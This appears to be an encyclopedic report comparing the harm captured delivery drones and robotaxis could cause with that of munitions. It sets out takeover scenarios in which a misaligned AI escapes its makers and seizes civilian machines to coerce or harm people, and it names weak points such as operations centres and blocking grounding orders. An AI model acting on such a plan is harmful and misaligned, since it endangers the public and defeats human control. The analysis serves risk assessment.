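# The destructive capacity of commandeered delivery drones and robotaxis compared with weapons

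## What a captured civilian fleet is, and how its force can be measured

A delivery drone is a small unmanned aircraft that carries parcels or meals to customers. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Software controls both, and companies run them in fleets and send them instructions over networks. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would happen if a hostile AI system commandeered such machines, meaning that it took control of them and used them for its own ends. The danger depends on how much death and damage the fleets could cause compared with the weapons armies already own, and on whether a government would give in or endure the harm.

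### An AI with no army

The scenario begins with a misaligned AI, one whose behaviour departs from what its designers and operators intended. In testimony reported by The Washington Times (2025), a researcher from RAND, an American policy research organisation, imagined such an AI with advanced programming skills escaping its makers' control and acting across computer networks on its own. It could do a great deal online but would have no soldiers, tanks or aircraft. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls this lack of a physical body the best counterargument to the idea that AI could take over the world. He replies that the system could take control of existing robots, including self-driving cars, or speed up robotics research and build its own fleet. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes,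 extends the argument to military hardware. AIs might already be operating armed drones for their owners, or might infiltrate computers so widely that they could "disable or control most others' equipment".

An AI could seize arsenals, build its own industry or take over civilian machines such as delivery drones and robotaxis. Arsenals hold by far the most destructive equipment, but much of it contains no computer to take over. GulfLINK, a US Defense Department site about the 1991 Gulf War, lists the Mk 84, a 900 kg aircraft bomb, as having no autopilot, control system or propulsion, so someone has to load it onto an aircraft and fly it to the target.

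Building an industrial base takes time. Ajeya Cotra's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in Asterisk, describes the end point as AI systems with factories, mines and robots that can keep growing without human labour. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising an interview on the subject, describes how this might start, with car factories switching to making robots, much as civilian plants switched to military goods in past wars. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman points out that an AI need not do this work itself. If people do not know that their computers are compromised, they will go on building automated factories and armies, and the takeover may consist of the army disobeying an order.

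An attacker who uses civilian machines doesn't have to break into an armoury or spend years building weapons, because the machines are already on the street and take instructions over a network all day. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that the immediate risk of deliberate physical harm comes from commercially available systems, such as four-legged robots and driving assistants, because armies do not yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat. They have in mind people who trick a robot's AI model into ignoring its safety rules. But the machine's weight and speed are the same whoever gives the orders, so the physical side of their argument also applies to an AI attacker.

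Shulman's account also gives a reason to doubt the scenario. An AI that moves early, before much automated hardware exists, will favour methods that need knowledge more than equipment, such as cyberattacks, theft and biological weapons, while one that can wait will get a purpose-built robot army. Captured taxis and parcel drones would therefore appeal mainly to an AI that had to act soon and needed physical force.

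### Destruction, disruption and coercion

Destruction means deaths and lasting physical damage, and a fleet's destructive capacity is how much of both it can cause. Disruption is loss of service, time or money without much lasting physical damage. A thousand cars that stop at rush hour cause a lot of disruption but almost no destruction. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm and withholding it if they comply.

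In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from what he called brute force. Brute force means taking something directly. An army can occupy a port without the owners' agreement if it is stronger than the port's defenders. Coercion works by influencing the victim's choices, so it is measured by what the victim fears to lose. Brute force succeeds when it is used, whereas the power to hurt succeeds best when held in reserve, because the expectation of more pain changes behaviour. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) observes that soldiers are uncomfortable with the term "brute force" because it suggests indiscriminate violence. Schelling did not mean it that way, and his term covers even the bloodless seizure of a bridge.

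One of Schelling's illustrations comes from traffic. A tank or a bulldozer can push through an intersection whatever other drivers want. An ordinary driver can only threaten a collision that would hurt both sides, and hope that the other driver values his car and his limbs enough to give way. Schelling adds that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." That was an aside in 1966, but it now applies to driverless cars. Whoever controls an empty one can threaten a human driver, who can threaten only somebody else's property in return.

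Unlike brute force, coercion works only if the victim knows what the attacker wants, believes that the pain depends on his own behaviour, and trusts that it will stop if he gives in. The two sides' interests must also leave room for a bargain. An AI that hid its part in an attack could not coerce anyone, because nobody would know what to concede, and an AI that wanted to kill everybody would have nothing to offer. Either AI would have to achieve its purpose by brute force, so only the fleet's destructive capacity would matter.

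Schelling also noticed that the same attack can be coercion at one level and a nuisance at another. German bombs in 1940 might have panicked Londoners, but to Churchill's government they were "a cause of inefficiency". They disrupted transport and made people late for work, and a few casualties were not going to change the government's decisions. Schelling wrote that the V-2 rocket needed "a punitive payload worth carrying", which Germany did not have. A payload is the weight a vehicle can carry beyond its own structure and energy supply. The V-2's was about a tonne of explosive, far more than a parcel drone can carry.

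Another of his observations points to an advantage of the captured fleet. Through most of history, an attacker had to beat the defending army before he could hurt the people behind it. This was not true in civil wars and insurgencies, where the attackers lived among their victims and no front line could separate them. Civilian drones and robotaxis are likewise already inside the city when an attacker takes control of them.

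### The measures, and a table of weapons to compare with

A munition is a device made to destroy, such as a shell, bomb or missile, and is usually measured by how much explosive it delivers. General Dynamics' *155MM ERA-HE* (2026), the maker's data sheet for an extended-range artillery shell, lists 22 pounds (10 kg) of TNT in a projectile of just under 99 pounds (45 kg). General Dynamics' *155MM M795 HE* (2020) lists 23.8 pounds (10.8 kg) for the standard shell of the US Army and Marines. Most of the remaining weight is steel, which breaks into fragments that explosive mass doesn't account for. Explosive mass also overstates the advantage of larger weapons, because the radius at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the mass, so eight times the explosive doubles the radius.

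A machine without explosive can still hit things. Its energy of motion is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

Kinetic energy is in joules when mass is in kilograms and speed is in metres per second. Dividing it by 4.184 million gives the TNT equivalent, the mass of TNT in kilograms that would release the same energy. One tonne moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) has 200,000 joules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 48 grams of TNT. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, but an object would have to travel at about 2,900 metres per second, far faster than any road vehicle, to have as much kinetic energy as its own mass of TNT would release.

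TNT equivalent measures the amount of energy, but not how fast it is released or where it goes. A kilogram of table sugar holds about four times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, but normally releases it much more slowly. Direction matters too, because a blast spreads in every direction and loses most of its energy to the air, while a moving vehicle transfers its energy to whatever it hits. So 48 grams of TNT exploding across the street might injure nobody, but a one-tonne vehicle with the same energy would probably kill a pedestrian it struck.

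The table lists four munitions for comparison. Figures for the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, come from the U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits its target. Its figures are commonly quoted estimates, which differ between versions. The shell's speed is a typical value for a gun firing at full charge, and the bomb's speed is an assumption.

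| Munition | Weight | Explosive | Range | Speed | Energy of motion as TNT | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 mm shell | under 45 kg | 10 to 10.8 kg | 22.5 to 30 km | about 800 m/s at the muzzle | 3.4 kg | General Dynamics |
| Shahed-136 drone | about 200 kg | warhead of about 50 kg, more in some versions | estimates from 1,000 to 2,500 km | about 185 km/h | 0.06 kg | open estimates |
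| Tomahawk, Block IV | 1,315 kg without booster | warhead of 454 kg, casing included | 1,600 km | about 880 km/h | 9.4 kg | U.S. Navy, CSIS |
| Mk 84 bomb | 925 kg | 429 kg | none of its own | 300 m/s assumed at impact | 10 kg | GulfLINK |

The Shahed's row is the most relevant to civilian fleets because the drone is slow, light and propeller-driven. Its warhead weighs roughly 800 times the TNT equivalent of its kinetic energy. Without the warhead, the aircraft weighs about 150 kg and hits with the energy of 47 grams of TNT, plus the energy of any fuel left to burn. Commandeering a civilian machine over a network gives someone control of its motion but does not supply an explosive.

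Range measures how far a weapon reaches, but for half the entries in the table it means little without the launcher. A shell needs a gun, and the Mk 84 bomb goes as far as its aircraft takes it. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* describes a tail kit that turns the Mk 84 into a guided bomb, and *Joint Direct Attack Munition JDAM* lists that version's range as up to 15 miles (24 km) from the point of release. A machine already in a city centre may need only a short range to reach everything worth attacking.

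Speed affects both kinetic energy and how long the defender has to react. A Tomahawk covers its 1,600 km range in about an hour and fifty minutes, while a Shahed would need more than eight and a half hours. Warning time matters less when nobody recognises the approaching machine as a threat, and a delivery drone gives no reason for alarm until it leaves its ordinary route.

Numbers are where civilian fleets might make up for weak individual machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) traces harm over a wide area to large munitions, to inaccurate delivery, or to many munitions landing at once. What matters for the last of these is how many machines an attacker can use together, which is always fewer than the fleet's owner has registered. Some are charging or under repair, and some will fail on the way. The mass a fleet delivers is

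M = N × a × s × m

where N is the number of machines, a the share ready to move, s the share that reach their targets and m the mass each one carries. Take an imaginary fleet of 10,000 drones carrying 1 kg apiece. If 60 percent are ready and half of those arrive, the fleet delivers 3,000 kg. Were every gram of it explosive, that would equal the filling of seven Mk 84 bombs.

Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, used more than 12,000 Mk 84 bombs at a listed price of $3,100 each, according to GulfLINK. Together they held over 5,100 tonnes of explosive, or about 120 tonnes for each of the campaign's 43 days. Matching one day's average with 1 kg loads would take about 120,000 successful deliveries. Cruise missiles are bought in far smaller numbers. Britain, the first foreign buyer of the Tomahawk, agreed in 1995 to acquire 65, according to the U.S. Navy. Their warheads weigh less than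 30 tonnes in total.

None of these measures accounts for how exposed the target is, which can matter more than everything they do measure. Saudi Arabia's Military Industries Corporation, in *Ammunition Filling Production*, lists bunkers and runways among the main targets of the Mk 84 bomb. A tonne of metal at city speed would do nothing to a bunker, but people on a pavement have no such protection. A shell's lethality also depends on its target. General Dynamics rates the M795 as 100 percent more lethal than its predecessor against people and 80 percent more lethal against trucks. *Explosive Weapon Effects* (2017), from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, treats whether an urban space is open or enclosed as a separate influence from explosive yield.

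Exposure to a captured fleet also changes by the hour. It would be highest at the start, before anyone knew what was happening. After that, people would stay indoors and the operators would start cutting machines off. This makes coercion harder, because an attacker has to announce a threat for it to work, and people take cover once they hear it.

### Two expectations

Forecasts about captured fleets conflict. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying AI-enabled adversaries, but acknowledge that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Their warning is based on the number of robots, their presence among people, and the possibility that one flaw could expose all of them at once.

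Machines built to carry groceries and passengers might instead be expected to make poor weapons. Delivery drones are kept light, and robotaxis are fitted with sensors and braking systems to avoid hitting anyone. The record of armed civilian-type drones partly supports this view. *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021) cites an open-source count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state groups, nearly all of them between August 2016 and March 2020 and 433 of them in the Middle East and North Africa. In one of these, in 2017, the Islamic State group dropped an explosive on a residential complex in Iraq and injured three people. Small drones can be made to kill, as Ukraine's camera-steered FPV drones do daily, but in all these cases somebody had put a weapon on the aircraft before it took off.

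## Delivery drones: payload, range and numbers beside those of munitions

Delivery drones usually carry parcels that weigh less than 4 kg. Three companies lead home delivery by drone in the United States: Amazon, with its Prime Air service; Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; and Zipline. Zipline began in 2016 by flying blood to rural hospitals in Rwanda and now makes more than 70 percent of its daily flights in the United States.

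### The fleets in late 2026

DroneXL's *Four delivery drones, one table* (2026) compares the companies' aircraft using filings with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Amazon's current model, the MK30, takes off vertically on six propellers, then cruises on wings. It is the heaviest of the group at 37.7 kg loaded, of which only 2.3 kg is cargo. Wing flies drones in two sizes, and the smaller carries about half as much cargo as the MK30 and weighs a sixth as much. Zipline's Platform 2 hovers about 100 metres up while it lowers a small pod that steers itself to the ground.

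Zipline's older Platform 1 is a fixed-wing aircraft that cannot hover. A catapult launches it, and it drops packages by parachute. Zipline's 2023 fact sheet lists a round-trip range of more than 120 miles (190 km), far longer than that of the other models, but the aircraft mostly serves medical networks in Africa.

The last column of the table gives each aircraft's kinetic energy, calculated from its full weight and highest listed speed. The weight of Platform 1 is a commonly quoted approximation.

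| Aircraft | Loaded weight | Payload | Reach from base | Speed | Energy of motion as TNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 37.7 kg | 2.3 kg | 12 km | 117 km/h | 4.8 g |
| Zipline Platform 2 | 28.6 kg | 3.6 kg | 16 km | 122 km/h | 3.9 g |
| Zipline Platform 1 | about 20 kg | 1.8 kg | over 95 km | 97 km/h | 1.7 g |
| Wing, larger model | 11 kg | 2.3 to 3 kg | about 10 km | 95 km/h | 0.9 g |
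| Wing, smaller model | 6.4 kg | 1 to 1.2 kg | about 10 km | 95 km/h | 0.5 g |

Wing's own figures differ slightly from those in its filings. Woodworth's *Customer demand and Wing’s Aircraft Library design approach shape new aircraft* gives a cruising speed of about 105 km/h, which would raise the energy by a fifth.

In China, the food-delivery company Meituan flies multi-rotor drones that carry a little over 2 kg for a few kilometres per flight, often to pickup kiosks on the street. By the end of 2024 it had completed more than 400,000 drone deliveries on about 50 routes. It generally reports the number of routes and orders, not the number of aircraft.

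The American companies do not publish fleet totals either. DroneXL asked Amazon in September how many MK30s were in service and got no answer (*Amazon Prime Air*, 2026). The best evidence comes from individual hubs, where the drones are based. Amazon's manager in Baton Rouge told a local club that the hub there holds 20 aircraft and can fly 10 at once, and the plan for Tallahassee is nearly identical. DroneXL counts 43 Amazon hubs that are approved or operating. If each held 20 aircraft, Amazon would have about 860, which is probably too high because many hubs are new. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports nearly 6,000 Amazon flights a day, which would be only about seven per aircraft for a fleet of 860.

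Zipline's chief technology officer told Scientific American (*Drone delivery has reached America's backyards*) that the company had expected 30 to 40 drones to serve a 10-mile (16 km) radius and now needs many more. DroneXL (2026) reports that a hospital service in Ohio uses four. In its filings, Wing puts its larger model at 20 to 30 percent of its fleets around Dallas and in central Florida but gives no total. These figures suggest hundreds of aircraft per company, or perhaps a few thousand in all.

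The number of drones at a single hub matters more than the national total, because an MK30 in Louisiana cannot reach Texas. The 20 drones at Baton Rouge can lift a combined 45 kg, slightly less than the warhead of one Shahed-136.

### Sprayers and cargo drones

The heaviest civilian drones in wide use spray crops. The Chinese manufacturer DJI estimated that farmers around the world were using about 400,000 of its agricultural drones at the end of 2024. One common model, the Agras T50, weighs about 100 kg when full and carries 40 kg of liquid or 50 kg of granules, which is as much as a Shahed's warhead weighs.

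The two machines have little else in common. The T50 flies at about 36 km/h, and a full load drains its battery within minutes, so an operator stands by to refill the tank and change the battery. A Shahed flies five times as fast and travels much farther.

Total payload is a poor guide to danger. Together, 400,000 sprayers carrying 40 kg each could lift 16,000 tonnes, three times the explosive in all the Mk 84 bombs of Desert Storm. But farmers and contractors own one or two each and leave them switched off for most of the year, and no company has them all in the air under a single control system. An attacker would have to compromise the manufacturer's software and then wait for thousands of owners to charge their drones and carry them outside.

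Cargo drones lift more than parcel drones but are rarer. DJI's FlyCart 30 carries 30 kg for about 16 km. Elroy Air, an American company, has designed an aircraft to carry about 136 kg for roughly 500 km, but it is still at the demonstration stage. AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) describes a first flight under a federal pilot programme in Louisiana on 31 August. In China, Tengden flew a twin-engined cargo drone in 2024 with a planned payload of 2 tonnes, more than the weight of two Mk 84 bombs. A handful of such aircraft could carry as much as a thousand parcel drones can. They are also few and large enough for operators to guard each one like an ordinary aeroplane.

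### Two worked examples

The first example is an MK30 without a weapon. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026), which approved Amazon's service in Kansas City, gives a maximum take-off weight of 83.2 pounds (37.7 kg) and a top cruising speed of 73 mph (32.6 metres per second). The energy of motion is

E = ½ × 37.7 × 32.6² ≈ 20,000 joules

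or 20 kilojoules, about as much as 5 grams of TNT would release.

An aircraft at the usual ceiling of 400 feet (122 metres) also has 45 kilojoules of potential energy. If it dived from there at full speed without air resistance, it would hit the ground with 65 kilojoules, equivalent to 16 grams of TNT. A thousand MK30s in level flight at top speed have a combined kinetic energy equivalent to 4.8 kg of TNT, less than half the filling of one 155 mm shell.

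As a second example, suppose an attacker controls 1,000 aircraft that can each lift 8 pounds (3.6 kg), as Platform 2 can. Together they could lift 3.6 tonnes, the weight of eight Tomahawk warheads. If 60 percent were ready and half of those arrived, as assumed earlier for the imaginary fleet, about 1.1 tonnes would get through, the weight of a little over two warheads.

This comparison holds only if someone has loaded the drones with explosives. A fleet that an AI seized during a working day would be carrying prescriptions and meals. Even an armed drone would carry only about a third as much explosive as a 155 mm shell, while a Tomahawk delivers its whole warhead to one point and can wreck a strong building.

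### What an unarmed drone does on impact

MK30s have accidentally hit several things. In October 2025, two of them struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, minutes apart, while returning to a warehouse. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Delivery Drones Crash Into a Crane in Arizona, Feds Investigating*, both fell and caught fire, but nobody was seriously injured. In February 2026, another flew into the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and landed on the pavement with its propellers still turning.

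The most recent crash was on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan. According to Gil, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo, then struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. It hit a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines. The only damage on the ground was to some roof shingles, and an Amazon crew removed the drone about three hours later with help from the local electricity company.

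DroneXL lists nine incidents involving the MK30 in the United States from December 2024 to November 2026, including emergency landings and a parcel that fell into a swimming pool. None caused a serious injury, but this is weak evidence about how an attack would affect people, because Amazon plans its flights to avoid them and a hostile controller might aim for them. The incidents are better evidence about damage to buildings, since a 38 kg aircraft that flies into an apartment block is destroyed without bringing the block down.

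Fire may be a greater danger than the impact. DroneXL (2022) describes an FAA report on an earlier Amazon model, the MK27, whose motors failed during a test in Oregon in 2021. The drone fell 160 feet (49 metres), its lithium battery burned fiercely, and the fire spread across several acres of wheat stubble. Lithium-ion cells hold roughly 0.7 megajoules per kilogram. Amazon has not answered DroneXL's questions about the MK30's battery, but if we assume it carries 10 kg of cells, a full charge holds about 350 times the aircraft's kinetic energy. The battery releases that energy as heat over minutes instead of as a blast, so the harm depends on what is nearby and how soon someone puts the fire out.

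Research on injuries mostly concerns smaller drones. ASSURE, a university group that does research for the FAA, reported in 2019 on 512 impact tests and simulations with drones and other objects weighing between 0.3 and 6 kg. Drones generally did less harm than rigid objects of the same weight at the same speed, because their frames bend and absorb part of the energy. Multi-rotor drones also have a lot of air resistance, which slows their fall. The heaviest objects in the tests weighed about as much as Wing's smaller aircraft. An MK30 weighs six times as much, so the finding that drones do less harm than rigid objects may not apply to it.

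The FAA's rules for flying small drones over people say that a drone must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 or 25 foot-pounds of energy (15 or 34 joules), depending on the category of flight. As a rough comparison, an MK30 at top speed carries about 600 times the higher figure in kinetic energy. Even if only a small part of that reached a person's body, a direct hit could easily kill. Wing's smaller aircraft carries about 65 times the higher figure and could also cause serious injury.

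An unarmed delivery drone is therefore dangerous to a person in its path but nearly harmless to a building. It can hit only once, whereas a shell's fragments can kill many people at once. If 1,000 captured drones each hit someone, about 1,000 people would die, but the real figure would be far lower because many drones would miss or come down where nobody was outdoors.

### What limits a captured fleet

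A drone's battery limits an attack in time as well as distance. An MK30 needs about 13 minutes at normal cruising speed to fly to the edge of its delivery area and back, and Wing's aircraft needs about 12. Platform 2 can travel 24 miles (39 km) one way between charging docks, which takes about half an hour. An attacker who doesn't need the aircraft back can use the charge meant for the return trip to go farther, but the range is still only tens of kilometres. Drones already in the air when the attack begins have used some of their charge.

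After that first flight, the fleet needs electricity and somewhere to land. In normal service an MK30 lands only at its hub, where staff could switch off the chargers or lock the aircraft away. Zipline's drones plug themselves into docks and can charge at a different dock from the one they left, so they could keep flying without human help until someone cut the power. Zipline manages all its American flights from two operations centres. An intruder might reach the whole fleet through them, but the staff there would also be well placed to notice a problem and ground the fleet.

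Loading is harder for an attacker to get around, because people do it. At a Zipline pickup point, restaurant or shop workers fill the container, and the equipment checks its size and weight. FreightWaves' *Google’s Wing introduces new delivery drone with double the payload* explains that shop staff can leave a package in Wing's Autoloader for a drone to collect, instead of attaching it themselves. They still have to pack it. An AI might deceive a worker into sending a dangerous parcel, but it would first have to get explosives made and brought to the shop. Repeating this for 1,000 drones would involve so many people that somebody would probably notice.

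Weather can ground or crash delivery drones. On 16 December 2024, two MK30s on test flights in Oregon fell from more than 200 feet (61 metres) within minutes of each other. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) traces the crashes to a software update that made the aircraft vulnerable to rain. Faulty altitude readings led them to shut off their motors as if they had landed. Amazon then paused deliveries nationwide.

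That accident also supports the RAND warning that one flaw could expose many robots at once, because a single update put the same fault into more than one aircraft, even without an attacker. But Amazon stopped the whole service when it learned of the problem. A captured fleet would be much more dangerous if the attacker could also block an order to ground it.

### What growth would change

All these fleets are expanding quickly. Amazon plans to reach nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026. Its goal for 2030 is 500 million drone deliveries a year, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* reports that Wing expects to fly from more than 270 Walmart stores by 2027, within reach of over 40 million people. Uber and Zipline aim for a million deliveries a day by the end of 2029, which DroneXL calculates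 is about 230 times Zipline's current worldwide rate.

Some of this may not happen. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2013 that he expected drone delivery within four or five years, but it took nine. Residents have also begun to object. In October 2026, the town meeting of Westborough, Massachusetts, voted 510 to 13 to ban commercial drone launch pads and drop zones.

Delivery companies now need individual approvals to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would make this easier by replacing those approvals with two standard routes, a permit and a certificate. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a permit would cover delivery drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and up to 100 active aircraft per operator, but not hazardous cargo. Larger operations would need a certificate, which involves closer FAA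 oversight. Supply Chain Dive reports that a certificate would allow delivery drones of up to 110 pounds (50 kg) and flights over city centres. The MK30 and the loaded Platform 2 are too heavy for a permit.

The rule was not yet final at the start of December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held it since 10 July, with a legal deadline of 7 December. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) estimates that deliveries under the rule could start one to two years after it is issued. Deliveries can increase before then, because the same assessment already provides for up to 1,150 a day from a single hub under the existing system.

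If delivery fleets grew, the limited number of drones would be the first constraint to disappear. Growth would also fill the gaps between delivery areas, so short range would matter less, and more automatic docks would make recharging easier. People would get used to seeing drones overhead and might be slower to notice one that had left its route.

The proposed rule would have much less effect on the impact energy of each drone. It caps speed at 87 knots (161 km/h) and weight at 1,320 pounds (599 kg), a weight limit meant for farm drones and a few other uses away from crowds. A drone at both limits would have the energy of 143 grams of TNT. A delivery drone at its 50 kg limit, flying at the same speed, would have the energy of 12 grams. An attacker would not obey the speed limit, but motors and airframes designed for it could not go much faster. The proposal would also require operators to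 adopt cybersecurity policies, though these might not keep out a capable AI.

Zipline's factory near San Francisco can build 15,000 drones a year. If it ran at full capacity for three years and every aircraft stayed in service, Zipline would have 45,000 drones that could together carry about 163 tonnes. That is more than the weight of explosive in the Mk 84 bombs dropped on an average day of Desert Storm, so a government would have to take the fleet seriously if anyone found a way to arm it. Without explosives, all 45,000 aircraft flying at top speed would have a combined kinetic energy equal to about 180 kg of TNT, less than half the filling of one Mk 84.

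## Robotaxis: weight, speed, numbers and where they can drive

A robotaxi at motorway speed has nearly fifty times the kinetic energy of an Amazon MK30, mainly because it weighs about 2.3 tonnes. Robotaxis are also easier to count than delivery drones, because US operators must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when their vehicles have a fault, even if the remedy is only new software. They must state how many vehicles each recall covers.

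### The fleets and their cities

Waymo, which like Wing belongs to Alphabet, has the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, and its recalls show the fleet's approximate size. A December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NHTSA count in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The count rose to 3,791 in May 2026 (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026) and 3,871 in July (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more recalls in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

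The fleet probably grew less between July and November than the totals in these filings suggest, because the filings don't all cover the same vehicles. The July recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a human driver. The November recalls also covered the sixth generation, which includes a van called the Ojai. About 300 Ojais were carrying passengers by August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

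Waymo plans to expand its fleet much faster, to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require about 3,500 more cars in little over a month.

Figures for the other companies are older. Pony.ai had 1,159 robotaxis at the end of 2025, mostly in China's largest cities, and aimed to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide, a Chinese company that also operates in Abu Dhabi, passed 1,000 in January 2026. The Chinese search company Baidu reported more than 1,000 for its Apollo Go service in mid-2025, a large share of them in Wuhan. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee inside, and started removing the employees in January 2026. Zoox, which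 Amazon owns, was running about 50 vehicles without steering wheels in Las Vegas and San Francisco in late 2025.

These counts add up to nearly 8,000, and the true total in late 2026 is probably above 10,000. No single break-in would capture them all, because each company has its own software and control centre.

The fleets are also spread across distant metropolitan areas. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of Waymo's cars in each metropolitan area in September 2026. The last column of the table divides the number of cars by the size of the area they serve, and is approximate because most of the figures are minimums.

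| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars | Service area | Cars per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 855 km² | 1.4 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 km² | 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 905 km² | 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | 390 km² | 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 km² | 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 km² | 0.8 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 km² | 0.6 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 km² | 0.8 |

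Orlando and Houston had just over 50 cars each, and San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen. In October, Waymo announced nearly 650 km² of new territory across five of its areas, which would reduce the number of cars per square kilometre there unless it added more. Even in Los Angeles, an attacker who seized the whole fleet would have about three cars per square kilometre, in a county with millions of ordinary cars.

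Some large cities have almost no robotaxis. Vital City's *Where's Waymo?* lists New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey as requiring a human safety operator behind the wheel, which effectively rules out a driverless taxi service. Waymo tested eight cars in New York City, and its permits ran out in March 2026.

### What a moving car can do

For a 2,300 kg car at 65 mph (29.06 metres per second, or 105 km/h), the energy of motion is

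E = ½ × 2,300 × 29.06² ≈ 971,000 joules

or about 1 megajoule, equivalent to 0.23 kg of TNT. It would take about 45 such cars to match the explosive energy in one 155 mm shell. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a more usual speed in a city, the figure falls to 34 grams.

All 4,488 Waymo vehicles travelling at 65 mph would have a combined kinetic energy equal to that of 1.04 tonnes of TNT, about the amount of explosive in two and a half Mk 84 bombs. On an average day of Desert Storm, American aircraft dropped more than a hundred times as much explosive in Mk 84s alone. At 25 mph, the fleet's total falls to 154 kg of TNT. Waymo's older cars are Jaguar I-Paces, which can reach about 200 km/h (124 mph). If the whole fleet could reach that speed and had enough empty road to do so, the total would be 3.8 tonnes.

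This sum understates the danger to people in the open, because a car can kill a pedestrian with a small fraction of its energy. If the car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 65 mph and carries them along, the pedestrian takes on about 30,000 joules, or 3 percent of the car's energy. The car loses about 3 percent of its speed and can go on to hit someone else. At 25 mph the pedestrian still takes on about 4,400 joules, some 130 times the higher of the FAA's two injury limits for drones. Brian Tefft estimated for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2011) that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10 percent when hit by a car at 23 mph, 50 percent at 42 mph and 90 percent at 58 mph.

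The same sum overstates the damage the cars could do to buildings. A car's front end is designed to crumple, which absorbs much of the energy, and the rest pushes on a small patch of wall near the ground. An explosion loads the whole face of a building within milliseconds. The bomb that tore open a federal office building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people, released the energy of roughly two tonnes of TNT beside one wall. The Waymo fleet's equivalent of one tonne would be spread across 4,488 separate collisions in cities from Miami to San Francisco. The Storefront Safety Council, a group that campaigns for barriers, estimates that cars already run into American buildings about 100 times a day. These crashes wreck shopfronts and sometimes kill people inside, but the buildings nearly always stay up.

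Like a drone, a robotaxi has far more energy in its battery than in its motion. An I-Pace's 90 kilowatt-hour pack stores 324 megajoules when full, equal to the energy of 77 kg of TNT and over 300 times the car's kinetic energy at 65 mph. Most collisions do not start a battery fire, but such a fire could spread through a garage or a depot full of parked cars.

### What limits a captured car

How much harm a hijacker could do depends first on which part of the system he controls. If he could only set destinations, he could crowd a street with cars, but their driving software would still brake for people. Waymo calculates that its cars have 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. To use the cars as weapons, he would have to override or replace that software, which is harder than setting a destination.

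The software also relies on detailed maps, which Waymo uses to decide where its cars may go. After a flooding incident in April 2026, the company began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at risk of flooding, according to a filing with NHTSA (2026). Such limits exist only in software, so they would restrict a hijacker less than they restrict Waymo. But an attacker would need some other way to steer beyond the mapped streets, and the cars might drive badly there.

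Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles (53.6 million km) in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If the fleet had about 2,150 cars, each averaged some 270 km a day. If they averaged 25 km/h while moving, a little under half of them were driving at a typical moment. The rest were waiting, charging or under repair, and an attacker might be able to use some of those too.

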